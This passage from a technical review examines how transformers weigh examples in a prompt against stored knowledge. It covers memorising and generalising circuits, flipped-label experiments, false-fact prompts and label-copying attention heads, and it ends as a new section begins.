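In the 2-point phases, the second attention layer does separate generalising from memorising. The generalising circuit is a statistical version of the induction head described earlier. At the final A in the sequence above, the second layer attends to every position right after an A, which are the two Bs and the C, and averages them. The result, two thirds B and one third C, is an estimate of what follows A. This circuit needs no stored tables, so it works just as well on a chain the model has never seen.

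The memorising circuit has three steps, which Gibson and colleagues call encode, pool and decode.

1. The first attention layer brings in the previous state, and the first feedforward block turns each neighbouring pair, such as "A then B", into a code.
2. The second attention layer averages the codes of all the pairs in the sequence, whatever the current state is. The result is a task vector that identifies the chain.
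3. The second feedforward block combines the task vector with the current state and produces the next-state probabilities from the matching table.

As a formula, with λ for the encoder and ψ for the decoder,

task vector = (1/n) × Σ λ(previous state, state), and prediction = ψ(current state, task vector).

The code for a pair has to be more than the sum of a code for each state, which makes the first feedforward block essential. If the code were only a sum, the average over all pairs would show only the frequency of the states, as how often each came first and second. The arithmetic puzzle has the same requirement, because an average of separate codes for 8, 6 and 14 would not show that the first two add up to the third.

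To trace each circuit, the researchers replaced the information passing between two components with its average over many sequences, one connection at a time, and measured how much the predictions changed. They then removed all the seemingly unimportant connections together to see whether the rest were sufficient. This worked well for the memorising circuit at 32 chains, but not at 64 or 128, where many more connections were needed to recover the model's performance.

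Patching also supports the account at these larger numbers. When the researchers took the task vector from a sequence generated by one chain and inserted it while the model processed a sequence from another, the model predicted from the first chain's table but still used the second sequence's current state, as the decoding step requires. They also trained linear decoders on the task vectors and found that the vectors encode the probability of each stored chain given the sequence, rather than the transition frequencies. The decoders therefore recover something very close to a Bayesian posterior, and the patching shows that the model uses the vector that contains it.

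### Why pooling is not the same as voting

Both 2-point circuits average evidence from many places in the prompt. The induction circuit averages what followed the current state, which leads to a proportional response, while the memorising circuit averages evidence about which stored rule applies. A researcher who found a head that averages in either way in a language model might mistake it for the tally that the majority-vote account requires.

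The difference appears when one state has followed the current state more often than another. Suppose the current state is A, and the sequence has so far moved from A to B three times and from A to C once. The model has stored two chains, one that moves from A to B 90% of the time and to C 10% of the time, and one that does the reverse. The four moves from A favour the first chain by 81 to 1, so on this evidence alone a memorising predictor with equal priors gives B a probability of 0.89, as in the urn example. If the moves from other states favour the second chain by 1,000 to 1, the combined odds of the first chain to the second become 81 to 1,000, and the probability of B drops to 0.16. The predictor then goes against the local majority, even though its priors are equal and it gives no position extra weight.

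An average also omits the number of pairs that went into it. A Bayesian predictor needs that number, because three reds and a blue should shift the odds less than thirty reds and ten blues. The formula gives the same task vector in both cases, so a decoder could only distinguish them if it received information about the sequence length some other way.

A circuit with the same structure as the memorising one can also generalise. Gibson and colleagues built a simplified network that can only encode, pool and decode. When trained on few chains, it memorised them. With many chains and a task vector of about 100 numbers or more, enough to hold every entry of a 10 by 10 table, it came close to the ideal generalising predictor without an induction head. In that case, the decoder read the transition frequencies directly from the vector. To tell which predictor such a circuit implements, researchers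 have to test it on rules outside its training set or examine what the pooled vector encodes.

### What sets the thresholds

The first threshold, between models that memorise directly and models that generalise first, was at about 94 chains. Gibson and colleagues explain it as a race between circuits. The induction circuit takes roughly the same time to form however many chains there are, but memorising takes longer as the number of chains grows. Whichever circuit starts to predict better first gets more influence on the output and so more of the training signal, which holds the other one back.

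They tested this by changing how quickly the model learned each circuit. Slowing only the learning of attention to the previous state, without changing the architecture or the data, roughly doubled the threshold. Giving the second feedforward block the identity of the chain, which speeds up memorisation, raised the threshold about tenfold. Knowing what a model was trained on is not always enough to know which predictor it uses. At 94 chains, among models that differed only in their random starting weights, some formed an induction head early and others did not form one within 50,000 steps.

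In the induction circuit, the first layer attends to the previous state and records it, and the second layer looks for matches. The circuit forms suddenly because neither part is much use without the other. In a simplified model with a parameter for each part, the researchers found that weak correlations in the data slowly push both parameters in the right direction until the parameters start to reinforce each other.

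Above a second threshold number of chains, the model never memorises, however long it trains. This threshold is less certain, because the error keeps falling slowly and a model might still change after the experiment ends. The researchers measured how much longer memorisation took to replace generalisation as they added chains, and extrapolated that the time would become infinite at about 7,000 chains. A separate extrapolation, from the share of chains that the models had memorised, gave about 5,000.

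They attribute the limit to capacity, mainly in the decoder. In the stripped-down network, removing one hidden layer from the decoder cut the threshold by a factor of ten, whereas adding one to the encoder made almost no difference. A rough count makes such a limit plausible. By the published dimensions, the transformer has about 91,000 parameters, too few to store exactly all 630,000 independent probabilities in 7,000 tables.

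Wurgaft and colleagues also allow for generalisation that lasts indefinitely, but for a different reason. In their formula, the time to memorisation grows without limit when the two predictors' predictions are so similar that memorising brings almost no gain, as with the five urns. Changing the size of the decoder while keeping the rules the same would help to tell the two explanations apart. Wurgaft and colleagues found that models with wider feedforward blocks memorised more, which fits a capacity limit, although they explain it by a smaller penalty on complexity.

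### Inferring a rule takes more than applying it

In Gibson and colleagues' 2-point memorising circuit, the identity of the chain becomes available only after the second attention layer, because the model has to combine neighbouring states into pairs before it can collect them. When state frequencies are enough to identify the chain, the first attention layer can collect them. The depth at which a probe can first read a rule therefore depends on what evidence identifies the rule. If a probe can read a rule only in a late layer, that does not necessarily mean the model considered several rules and resolved a conflict between them.

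Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-Task Recurrence*, measured how much harder a task becomes when a model has to infer the rule. Their sequences are numbers from 0 to 126, each calculated from the two before it:

next = a × last + b × second last (mod 127).

With a = 1 and b = 1, the sequence 1, 2 continues with 3 and then 5. With a = 2 and b = 3, it continues with 7 and then 20. In one condition, a tag before each number shows which rule to apply. In the other, the model has no tags and has to identify the rule from the numbers so far.

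Chen and colleagues found that a two-layer transformer learned ten rules with tags identifying them but only two without tags. Adding depth or width raised the number of untagged rules to three, but no model size they tried learned four when trained on all of them together. The two-layer model did learn four when the rules were introduced one at a time, so its size was not the obstacle. A similar comparison could be made with single-digit arithmetic prompts by naming the majority's rule in the prompt. If a language model still followed the outlier, the error would be in applying the rule rather than in inferring it.

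In *How Do Transformers Learn In-Context Beyond Simple Functions?* (2023), Guo, Hu and colleagues trained transformers on data in which a fixed function transformed each input and a linear rule, different for each prompt, turned the result into the output. The lower layers learned to apply the fixed function, and the upper layers worked out the linear rule from the examples. In a harder version with a mixture of fixed functions, the researchers described a "post-ICL representation selection mechanism", in which the selection happens after in-context learning (ICL).

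If that is right, a model could work with several candidates in parallel and choose between them near the end. Xiong and colleagues' construction also computes an answer for every task before weighting the answers. Both would fit the late emergence of the two rule names in Jiao and colleagues' readings, but so would an early choice. Guo and colleagues' models stored the fixed function in their weights and used it to learn the linear rule from the examples, so stored knowledge and learning from the prompt need not compete.

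### From small models to language models

Gibson and colleagues suggest that larger transformers follow the same general plan as their memorising circuit, in which early layers compile evidence from parts of the prompt, attention pools it into a task vector, and later layers apply the vector to the query. The task vectors in pretrained models and the circuits that Bakalova and colleagues traced fit this plan. But the plan gives only the order of the steps, so it is consistent with a majority vote, a prior or a proportional response. Gibson and colleagues note that nobody has yet found the circuit that produces such task representations in large language models.

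Thresholds such as 94 or 7,000 chains do not carry over to language models, because each is specific to one architecture, one kind of rule and one training procedure. Language models also don't have a single value of task diversity. Addition appears many times in their training data, while a made-up mapping from words to colours may never appear, so the same model could recognise one rule and work out the other from the prompt. Near-perfect answers after four examples suggest recognition, because after four red balls and no blue ones, the generalising predictor still gives blue a probability of 1/6, far more than the language models gave to operations that were absent from the prompt.

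A bigger gap is that the comparisons with the ideal predictors did not set two rules against each other in one prompt. In the urn, regression and Markov-chain experiments, a single rule generated each sequence. A blue ball from a mostly red urn is unlikely, but it does not break the urn's rule as 7 ? 2 = 5 breaks addition. The classification prompts combined several item-label pairs, but each pair gave the label of its own item. In the tagged sequences of Chen and colleagues, the rule could change at every step, but a tag always named the one to apply. Xiong and colleagues' small models show why it is risky to extrapolate from these experiments to prompts with competing rules. On mixed prompts, the models' probabilities roughly followed the mixture of rules. A memorising predictor might seem the obvious description of models that learned only eight or ten rules, but one that allowed for occasional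 errors would have put nearly all the probability on the majority's rule.

These experiments also did not vary how common each rule was. Gibson and colleagues drew the chain for each training sequence with equal probability, and Wurgaft and colleagues also picked rules uniformly at random. Their results show that models can restrict themselves to rules from training, which is half of the memorised-prior account. They do not show whether a model would follow a rule that was 99 times as common in training when most of the examples in the prompt fit another rule. Testing this in models of this size would take little compute. Researchers could train one model with rule A more common and another with rule B more common, then give both the same mixed prompts. If the two models' log-odds differ by a fixed amount at every mix of examples, and that amount matches the difference in training frequencies,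 the prior account would have passed a test that cannot be run on pretrained language models.

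## Examples that contradict what the model already knows

Researchers can be sure that a model has a prior even if they did not control its training. If a model labels film reviews correctly without examples, or names Poland's capital when asked, its training must have left a preference for those answers. Researchers can then contradict that preference in a prompt and measure how much contradiction it takes to change the answer.

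### Random labels and flipped labels

An early result suggested that wrong examples hardly matter. When Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the labels in the examples with random ones in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, accuracy barely fell across a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks. They concluded that examples mainly show a model the possible labels, the kind of text to expect and the format to use.

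The log-odds formula suggests another reading. With two labels assigned at random, about half are right, so the examples support the usual labelling and its reverse about equally. The term for the examples is then close to zero, and the prior determines the answer. A strict majority vote would apply the reversed labels in roughly half of the prompts, and a proportional model would give them about half the probability, so neither account is consistent with a small drop.

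The drop isn't always small, though. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, point out that wrong labels had a large effect on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, in Min and colleagues' own results. In Halawi and colleagues' experiments, 40 examples with random labels lowered GPT-J's accuracy by 15 percentage points.

Flipped labels are a harder test because every example supports the same wrong rule, such as labelling good reviews negative. The usual reference is *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (Wei and colleagues, 2023). According to *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025), Wei and colleagues found that models the size of GPT-3 could eventually adopt flipped labels but smaller ones could not.

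Krishna Kumar tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. Without examples, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 labelled 90% and 92% of reviews correctly on two film-review datasets. One flipped example lowered this by only 5 to 10 points. With eight, the model gave the flipped label on 53% and 52% of reviews. A majority vote, a proportional response and a position-weighted vote would all have applied the flipped rule almost every time, since no example supported the usual one. Only the memorised-prior account predicts this much resistance. (Some of it may come from the prompt, which still asked for the sentiment of each review.)

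A result near 50% on a two-label task could also mean that the model answers at random. Classifying news stories into four topics helps distinguish the two cases. On this task, the model gave the correct topic 44% of the time, the flipped topic 21%, and one of the other two 35%. The flipped topic made up 37% of its errors, only slightly more than the third expected by chance. The examples therefore disrupted the model's usual labelling without teaching it the new one. Eight examples provide only about two per topic, which may be too few.

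Krishna Kumar nevertheless concludes that models of this size cannot override the meaning of labels, citing an "override rate" of zero. That rate counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped one. No answer can match both, so even a model that followed the flipped rule perfectly would score zero.

### Where true and false examples diverge

Halawi and colleagues examined how deep in a model false examples take effect. They tested eight pretrained models with 410 million to 20 billion parameters (GPT-2 XL, GPT-J, GPT-NeoX, Llama 2 and four sizes of Pythia), as well as three instruction-tuned versions. The 14 datasets covered sentiment, hate speech, paraphrase, inference between sentences, and topics. In a toy dataset, the task was to classify words as plants, sports or animals.

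For each model and dataset, the researchers sampled 1,000 prompts with up to 40 examples (20 for GPT-2 XL). In the main condition, they swapped the labels consistently within each prompt, for example by labelling every sports story "business". With 40 such examples, GPT-J's accuracy was 28 points lower than with correct ones. On tasks with more than two labels, it chose the specific wrong label used in the examples about twice as often as it did without examples, so it was following the false rule rather than just making more mistakes.

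They then applied the logit lens at every layer. In the early layers, accuracy was similar whether the examples were true or false. Accuracy then kept rising with true examples and fell with false ones. They defined the critical layer as the point where this gap first reaches half its final size. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, it lay between layers 13 and 14 for all but two datasets. It was layer 9 in Pythia-6.9B and between layers 13 and 17 in Llama 2.

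On all but one dataset, GPT-J answered prompts with false examples better when it was stopped after layer 16 than when the whole model ran. Halawi and colleagues call this "overthinking". The table shows average accuracy when they switched off everything after a chosen layer, or only the attention heads or only the feedforward blocks in those later layers.

| Model | False examples, full model | No late layers | No late heads | No late feedforward blocks | True examples, full model | True examples, no late layers |
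|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 42.0% | 44.6% | 46.1% | 42.9% | 54.2% | 53.7% |
| GPT-J | 37.4% | 47.7% | 47.6% | 38.0% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2% | 46.1% | 44.4% | 44.8% | 61.7% | 62.2% |

In GPT-J, removing the late heads recovers as much accuracy as removing the late layers, and removing the feedforward blocks recovers almost none. This suggests that attention brings in the false labels. The evidence from the other two models is much weaker. GPT-NeoX gains less than a point, well within the standard error of 1.5, and loses accuracy if only its heads are removed.

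### Heads that copy labels from similar examples

To find the heads responsible, Halawi and colleagues scored how much each one attends to the labels of examples in the query's class:

score = attention to labels in the query's class − attention to all other labels / (number of labels − 1).

If the query is "beet" and a head gives 0.5 of its attention to the labels of other plants and 0.2 to the remaining labels, its score is 0.5 − 0.2/2 = 0.4. Setting the outputs of the five heads in GPT-J that scored highest on the toy dataset, about 1% of all its heads, to zero shrank the accuracy gap between true and false examples by 38.9% on average across the 14 real datasets. Accuracy with true examples fell by 1.3 points. The five heads raised the logit of the false label by 6.5 more than that of the correct one. For random sets of heads, this difference averaged −0.04.

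The score doesn't depend on whether a label is false, although Halawi and colleagues call these heads "false induction heads". A head that copies labels from examples of the same class will copy correct labels from correct examples, as Gao and Gao's label-copying heads do. Removing the five heads probably lowers accuracy only slightly in that case because the model can already do the task. They look more like a way for the model to use evidence from the examples than a mechanism for error. Jiao and colleagues' "susceptible" heads are also late in the model, and some of them could be the same kind of component.

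In one condition, which comes closer to a conflict between examples, half of the 40 examples had correct labels and half had swapped ones. GPT-J lost 12 points. A prior for the correct labels should break the tie in their favour and leave little loss. The proportional account predicts a loss of roughly half the full 28 points, as does a vote that breaks ties at random. The result therefore counts against a strong prior combined with heavily weighted examples, though correct labels may also help in other ways, and 20 of them may help less than 40.

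At 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% false labels, GPT-J's accuracy moved smoothly between the two extremes. The model could be responding in proportion to the share of false labels, or each input could have a sharp threshold at a different percentage, which would also look smooth when averaged over 14 datasets. Removing the five heads helped less in the half-and-half condition, where it closed 15.1% of the gap on average and widened it on some datasets. How these heads behave when examples disagree is therefore much less clear than the headline figure suggests.

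### Is the stored answer really first?

The layer pattern suggests that a model first forms an answer from its weights and later adjusts it to the examples. In the log-odds formula, the prior would enter in the early layers and the examples in later ones. Halawi and colleagues found some support for this when they replaced the labels "Positive" and "Negative" in the film-review task with A and B. With false examples, early decoding beat chance for the original labels but not for A and B, so the early answers relied on what the label words mean.

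However, the two stages overlap. When Halawi and colleagues cut GPT-J off after layer 16, its accuracy was 64.0% with true examples and 47.7% with false ones. That gap of 16.3 points is 58% of the gap in the full model. So the examples have already affected the layer that gives the best answers to misleading prompts.

Their measure also makes early layers seem closer to producing an answer than they are. On a two-label task, an answer counts as correct if the right label's probability exceeds that label's median across the dataset. Suppose an early layer gives "Positive" a probability of 0.02% for good reviews and 0.01% for bad ones, the reverse for "Negative", and nearly all the remaining probability to unrelated words. Its calibrated accuracy would be 100%, although a model stopped there would output neither label. Without this calibration, early-layer accuracies were much noisier and fell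 to the baseline on some datasets, but overthinking still appeared on most.

The effect also depends on how the prompt is worded. Of 15 prompt formats for one film-review dataset, ten showed accuracy rising and then falling across the layers when the examples were false, four did not, and one worked badly even with true examples. However, Belrose and colleagues also found overthinking in other models using the tuned lens, so the logit lens alone does not explain it.

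### A later test with wrong sums

Nobody seems to have rerun these classification experiments on the models of 2025 or 2026. In the closest follow-up, *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) tested six models on arithmetic. They gave the models examples such as 1 + 1 = 3 and 2 + 2 = 5, followed by 3 + 3. The rule in the examples adds 1 to the correct sum, so it gives 7 instead of 6. All six models, which had 7 to 14 billion parameters, followed the new rule better with more examples, and two were almost perfect with eight. Models of this size can therefore override a strong prior, so the limit that earlier work attributed to size evidently depends on the task as well.

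Ye and colleagues traced the mechanism mainly in Gemma-2 9B, which has 42 layers. Heads at each example's answer detect that the number differs from the expected sum. At the final equals sign, six later heads attend to those positions and pass on the "add one" step. The researchers call these function induction heads, because they carry an operation where ordinary induction heads copy a token. Each supplies part of the step. For instance, one promotes the next number up, while another promotes all larger digits.

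With 16 examples, the model gave the shifted answer 86% of the time. When Ye and colleagues replaced the six heads' outputs with those from a prompt of ordinary sums, it gave the ordinary answer 100% of the time. Setting the outputs to zero or to an average had the same effect, while replacing the outputs of six random heads had almost none. This result is much clearer than the one in GPT-J. The logit lens also showed the ordinary and shifted prompts diverging only after layer 25, which is what we would expect if the model first recalled the stored answer and corrected it late.

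Their measurements also allow the swap test described earlier, because they ran the same prompts with ordinary and with shifted examples. The ordinary answer led by 7.17 logits in the first case and trailed by 1.26 in the second. Half the sum of 7.17 and −1.26 is 2.96, which corresponds to a prior of about 19 to 1 for ordinary addition. Half their difference is 4.2, so the examples changed the odds by a factor of about 68 in either direction. (This assumes that ordinary and shifted examples count equally, which they may not, since a wrong sum is more surprising.)

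A prior can be harder to overcome when the new rule is more complicated. Ye and colleagues also gave 32 examples of base-8 addition to Gemma-2. On sums where both digits of the answer differ between base 8 and base 10, the model gave the base-10 answer in 68 of 100 prompts and the correct base-8 answer in 16.

### Stored facts and a single false statement

Memorised facts are another prior that researchers can check. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) tested 31 models on prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". They recorded how often a model gave the false capital a higher probability than the real one. The table shows some results for the Pythia models, which all learned from the same amount of text.

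| Pythia model | One false statement | "… is not London" | False statement, then 128 tokens of unrelated prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 96% | 97% | 93% |
| 410M | 89% | 81% | 90% |
| 1B | 84% | 68% | 70% |
| 1.4B | 47% | 27% | 95% |
| 2.8B | 29% | 9% | 93% |
| 6.9B | 54% | 23% | 81% |
| 12B | 51% | 9% | 62% |

Repeating the false statement once raised every model size to between 85% and 97%. The number of copies therefore matters, as it does in a majority vote and in the Bayesian formula. But the percentages don't show how much each copy changes the odds, because they measure how often the planted city is ahead, not by how much. Suppose the log-odds for the planted city follow a bell curve across prompts. To get from 29% to 85%, a second copy must shift the curve by about 1.6 standard deviations. That shift multiplies the odds by about 5 if one standard deviation is 1 unit of log-odds,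 and by nearly 120 if it is 3 units.

Because the percentages were already high, four and eight copies could add at most 15 points, and a levelling-off there doesn't mean that extra copies have no effect. The models also differ widely after one copy of the statement but look almost alike after two, so anyone who tested only two copies might conclude that the prior was weak in all of them. Reporting average log-odds would avoid both problems.

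Counting can't be the whole explanation either. In Pythia-2.8B, a passage about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the planted city's share from 29% to 93%, although it added no evidence about Poland. When the passage came before the statement, the share was only 41%. If the model were just favouring recent text, the share would have been higher with the passage first. In models outside the Pythia family, the same kind of passage sometimes raised the planted city's share and sometimes reduced it by as much as 39 points.

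The smallest model preferred London about equally often whether the prompt asserted or denied that London was the capital. It was apparently repeating the name, so an answer that agrees with the prompt need not mean that the model accepted the claim. Mentioning the name a second time may therefore strengthen copying without adding evidence for the claim.

In these experiments, the best evidence for a prior comes from differences between countries. Pythia-12B gave the real capital in 11% of prompts about the 10% of countries with the rarest names, and in 75% of prompts about the 10% with the most common names. Seventeen of the 31 models clearly showed this trend, which the memorised-prior account predicts. Qwen3-14B did not, but it gave the real capital in at most 2.4% of prompts in any group, so any trend could only be small.

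Even so, the strength of the prior for a fact depends on how the prompt is worded. When Fouilhé and colleagues ended the prompt with "Of course, the capital of Poland is" instead of a question, Qwen3-14B's preference for real capitals rose from 0% to 95%. Larger models also tended to rely more on stored facts, whereas in the work on flipped labels they followed the examples more. These findings are compatible if larger models both remember more facts and infer rules better, since one false statement about Poland gives them no rule to infer.

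In every model family, the logit lens showed the real and planted capitals separating clearly only in the second half of the network, so it does not show the stored fact first either. Models may therefore start with the stored answer and correct it late in some classification and arithmetic tasks, but not in conflicts in general.

### What happens without attention

If attention heads make a model follow text that contradicts what it knows, a model without attention might follow such text less. Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, compared Pythia models with attention-free Mamba models of similar size trained on the same data. They planted one false statement about a familiar fact among 8 or 30 unrelated true ones and asked the models to answer only from the text. Pythia-2.8B repeated the falsehood in 650 of 666 cases and Mamba-2.8B in 566.

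The gap was wider in the longer texts, where Pythia repeated 96% of the falsehoods and Mamba 76%. Pythia also repeated more falsehoods in the other pairs from 410 million parameters up, including on facts that both models knew. Failure to read the text does not explain the difference in the larger models, because Mamba-2.8B found the answer in 7 of 8 cases when a planted true statement was its only source. However, the two designs differ in more than attention, and Mamba's results vary oddly with size. The 1.4-billion-parameter version repeated only 29% of the falsehoods in the longer texts, far fewer than the next smaller and next larger versions.

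These texts contained up to 30 true statements for each false one, and Pythia still followed the false one almost every time. So it uses the one line about the fact in question rather than tallying how reliable the whole text is. This fits the idea that an example counts for more when it resembles the query. The experiment can't test whether Pythia counts statements about the same fact, because no text contained more than one. Pythia's result is also close to the maximum, presumably because the prompt included an instruction to use only the text. Without that instruction, the same Pythia-2.8B had followed a prompt containing a single false capital only 29% of the time.

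### Why two new rules are a different problem

In nearly all of these experiments, one of the competing rules comes from the model's weights and has no examples in the prompt. The results can therefore show that the effect of examples accumulates, but not whether the model tracks how many examples a rule has or how many more it has than its rival. Wessel's single-pattern prompts have the same limitation. In the puzzle from the first section, addition and subtraction both have examples, so the number of examples for one rule and its margin over the other can vary separately.

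Ablation would also have a different meaning in the puzzle. Removing six heads from Gemma-2 restored ordinary addition because the plus sign already indicates what to do, whereas the puzzle's question mark doesn't. If the same kind of head carried both of the puzzle's rules, ablating it would remove the evidence for both addition and subtraction. The answer would then depend on whatever preference remained, so a return to addition would show the model's prior and wouldn't mean that a mistake had been corrected.

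The strength of these priors doesn't carry over either. "Positive" has a fixed meaning, and 1 + 1 = 3 is rare in ordinary text. Subtraction is common, so a model may have only a slight preference between addition and subtraction when the symbol is neutral. The flipped-label results show that a prior can withstand eight opposing examples, but they give no reason to expect an equally strong prior for a neutral symbol.

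Researchers could use Ye and colleagues' task to connect the two problems by mixing ordinary and off-by-one sums in the same prompt and varying the proportions, once with a plus sign and once with a question mark. If the plus sign only adds a prior for ordinary addition, replacing it with a question mark should shift the log-odds by the same amount in every mixture. If the shift changes with the mixture, the symbol also affects how much each example counts, and estimates from tasks with familiar symbols would not apply to tasks with neutral symbols.

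## Two values stated for the same fact

A prior for ordinary addition favours particular content. Training could also teach a model how to treat repetition, regardless of what is repeated. Liao and Liang (2026) studied this in *Shortcut Before Circuit* by training small transformers on an artificial language. Each document assigns fresh values to its facts, so a model can't learn to expect any particular value.

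### A document with an outdated value

Each document is a list of statements, followed by a question about one of the facts. A statement names an entity, an attribute and a value. The real documents contain 45 to 55 statements made of arbitrary symbols, but a short one in words might look like this:

```
Mara  job   baker
Ivo   town  Leeds
Mara  job   baker
Mara  job   baker
Ivo   town  Leeds
Mara  job   pilot
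Ivo   town  Leeds
Ivo   town  Derby
Mara  job   ?
```

The correct answer is Mara's most recent job, pilot. Copying the last value in the document would give Derby, which belongs to a different fact. A majority vote among the statements about Mara's job would give baker.

A model could also find the answer without using the order of the statements. Baker appears three times and pilot once, so "take the rarest" gives the same answer as "take the latest". The two rules agree on every training document, because the language repeats the old value and states the new one exactly once. (If a document has room for only one copy of the old value, the two values tie, and the researchers count the later one as the rarer.)

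Liao and Liang trained 75 models with 26 million parameters each, using three random seeds for each of 25 settings. The settings combined five repetition counts, from 3 to 16, with five typical distances between the new value and the question.

### Swapping the counts

To separate the two rules, the researchers edited new documents and gave them to the trained models. They kept the first copy of the old value and changed the other copies to the new value:

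```
Mara  job   baker
Ivo   town  Leeds
Mara  job   pilot
Mara  job   pilot
Ivo   town  Leeds
Mara  job   pilot
Ivo   town  Leeds
Ivo   town  Derby
Mara  job   ?
```

Baker is now the rarest value, but pilot is still the latest, so the correct answer is the same. The length of the document and the position of the answer don't change either. The researchers then calculated

shift = log(p(baker) / p(pilot)) after the edit − log(p(baker) / p(pilot)) before it.

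The shift is zero for a model that uses only the order of the statements. It is positive if the model favours rare values or suppresses repeated ones, and negative if the model accumulates repetitions.

In the weighted-vote formula from earlier, each statement adds wᵢ × log((1 − e)/e) to the log-odds of its value, so changing one line from baker to pilot lowers baker's log-odds by twice that amount. With equal weights and e = 0.1, changing two lines produces a shift of −8.8. Giving the last statement about Mara extra weight doesn't affect this shift, because the edit doesn't change that line. A position-weighted vote therefore also predicts a negative shift, or none if the changed lines have no weight. The proportional account predicts −2.2, because baker's share of the statements falls from 75% to 25%.

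In this formula, the shift can be positive only if e is above one half. This is the unusual case mentioned earlier, in which training teaches a model that the rarer of two values is usually right.

### Most finished models favour the rarer value

All 75 models answered at least 99.9% of ordinary test documents correctly, so accuracy could not show which rule they used. The models did differ on the edited documents. The table gives the percentage of documents with a positive shift, averaged over the five distances. Liao and Liang used up to 400 documents per model.

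| Repetitions of the old value in training | First seed | Second seed | Third seed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27% | 54% | 63% | 48% |
| 5 | 70% | 70% | 91% | 77% |
| 8 | 89% | 87% | 81% | 86% |
| 12 | 99% | 91% | 98% | 96% |
| 16 | 99% | 68% | 96% | 88% |

With five or more repetitions, most shifts were positive, the opposite of what accumulation predicts. In one model trained with 16 repetitions, the median shift was 1.83, so making the old value rarer typically multiplied its odds by about 6. The answer may not change, though, because the correct value may still be much more likely.

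The percentages in the row for three repetitions can mislead because they don't show the size of the shifts. Most shifts in the first seed's models were negative, but the medians were only −0.01 to −0.09, which lowers the odds by at most 8%. No finished model in any row had a median below −0.09. The models therefore range from nearly ignoring the counts to clearly favouring the rarer value, and none accumulates repetitions to any important degree.

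Whether the repetitions themselves caused the pattern is less certain. Documents with more repetitions have room for fewer facts, about 9 with 16 repetitions and 28 with three. In one eight-repetition setting, shortening the documents to about 9 facts raised the share of positive shifts from 45–76% to 95–99%. The number of facts or the length of the document may therefore also matter.

The edited documents are also unlike anything in training, where the current value never appeared more than once. In the worst case, the models gave an average of 41% of the probability to answers other than the two values. But the same edit to a fact the question did not ask about changed the log-odds by at most 0.015, so the edit does not seem to disturb the models in general.

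### The same training, different mechanisms

In 13 of the 25 settings, the share of positive shifts differed by more than 30 percentage points between the three seeds. The largest difference was 87.9 points, in the setting with three repetitions and a typical distance of eight statements, where the shares were 9.8%, 47.7% and 97.7%. The sampling error is at most 2.5 points, so testing more documents would not have revealed this variation between seeds. Training only the first or only the third model would have produced a result with very strong statistical support.

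The contrast is still real, but less dramatic given the sizes of the shifts. The first model's median shift was −0.02, so the counts had almost no effect on it. In the third model, the edit typically multiplied the old value's odds by a factor of 2 to 4.

Liao and Liang attribute the variation to the fact that the two rules, taking the latest value and taking the rarest, give the same predictions on every training document. Training therefore doesn't favour either rule, and the outcome depends on incidental details of the run. Doubling the length of one model's training schedule, with the same seed, raised its share of positive shifts from 35% to 91%. In another model, the share rose from 34% at step 10,000 to 86% at step 12,000, while accuracy stayed at 100%.

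Models were much more consistent in when they learned to look up the right fact. They took an average of 4,200 to 6,100 steps with three repetitions, depending on the seed, and about 400 steps with 12 or 16. The training data therefore influenced when the ability appeared, much as task diversity influenced the phases of the Markov-chain models. The data also affected how strongly a model responded to the counts. In 65 of the 75 runs, documents with more copies of the old value produced a larger shift in the direction the model already leaned.

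The researchers acknowledge that the explanation still needs a control. They could add training documents in which the latest value is also the most repeated, so that training penalises choosing the rarest value. If the explanation is right, models with different seeds should then agree.

The heads that Jiao and colleagues found in Qwen3-4B can help to explain how that model handles an outlier, but finding them doesn't show that the same training text would produce the same heads in another run. It is hard to guess how much language models vary in this way, because the latest value and the rarest value in ordinary text probably agree often but not always. Supporting a general claim about what training produces requires several models trained with different seeds.

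### Measuring before the mechanism exists

Before they learn to look up facts, some of the models copy the value at a fixed distance from the end of the document. If one, two or three statements separate the new value from the question, each equally often, copying from the best fixed distance is right a third of the time. In a side experiment with two repetitions, two models were still copying this way when training ended, with accuracies of 32.6% and 32.5%.

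When Liao and Liang applied their test just before the lookup formed, fewer than 20% of the shifts were positive in 32 of the 75 runs. The model could not yet find the statements about Mara's job, so it could not have been counting them, even though the test result looks like strong evidence of accumulation.

The shortcut alone could produce negative shifts. In the example, a model that copies the value five lines from the end would copy baker from the original document and pilot from the edited one, so baker's odds would fall. The researchers find this kind of explanation natural, but they couldn't test it because they didn't know which distance each model used.

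The abstract describes these reversals as happening at unchanged accuracy. But the paper also reports that accuracy jumps to about 100% when the lookup forms, so a low score would have been a warning in these 32 runs. The description is a much better fit for the model that changed between steps 10,000 and 12,000. That model could look up facts from step 5,000, so checking for the ability first would not have prevented a misleading result.

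### An outlier can win without a prior for its content

A language model may follow the single subtraction in the arithmetic puzzle because it has a prior for subtraction, gives that line extra weight, or treats it as similar to the query. These experiments add the possibility that training taught the model that a repeated claim is out of date when a different one appears. Ordinary text has such cases, as when several messages mention a meeting on Monday before another moves it to Tuesday.

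The model would learn this habit in training, but the habit would not favour any particular rule. The swap test would therefore distinguish it from a prior, because the outlier would have the same advantage whichever rule it followed. Adding more majority examples could even increase that advantage, whereas under a majority vote the advantage would shrink.

In the models that Jiao and colleagues tested, the habit could be at most a tendency, because the models usually still gave the majority's answer. The habit would also have to apply only to rules that appear in the prompt, because the models would have done badly on clean prompts if every example of addition made them less likely to add.

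The arithmetic prompts can separate "rarest" from "latest", which always picked out the same rule in the artificial language. When the outlier is on the first line, its rule is the rarest, but the latest rule is the majority's. Jiao and colleagues' existing outputs allow this comparison.

Values also differ greatly from rules, because a repeated word such as "baker" is easier to recognise than a repeated operation, as with the GPT-2 head that counts "games". Liao and Liang tested one artificial language, mostly at one model size. In a smaller check with 4 and 12 layers, the direction of the shift varied about as much with depth as with the seed. Their results show that training can produce a preference for the less frequent value, but not that any language model has such a preference for rules.

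### Agreement between retrieved documents

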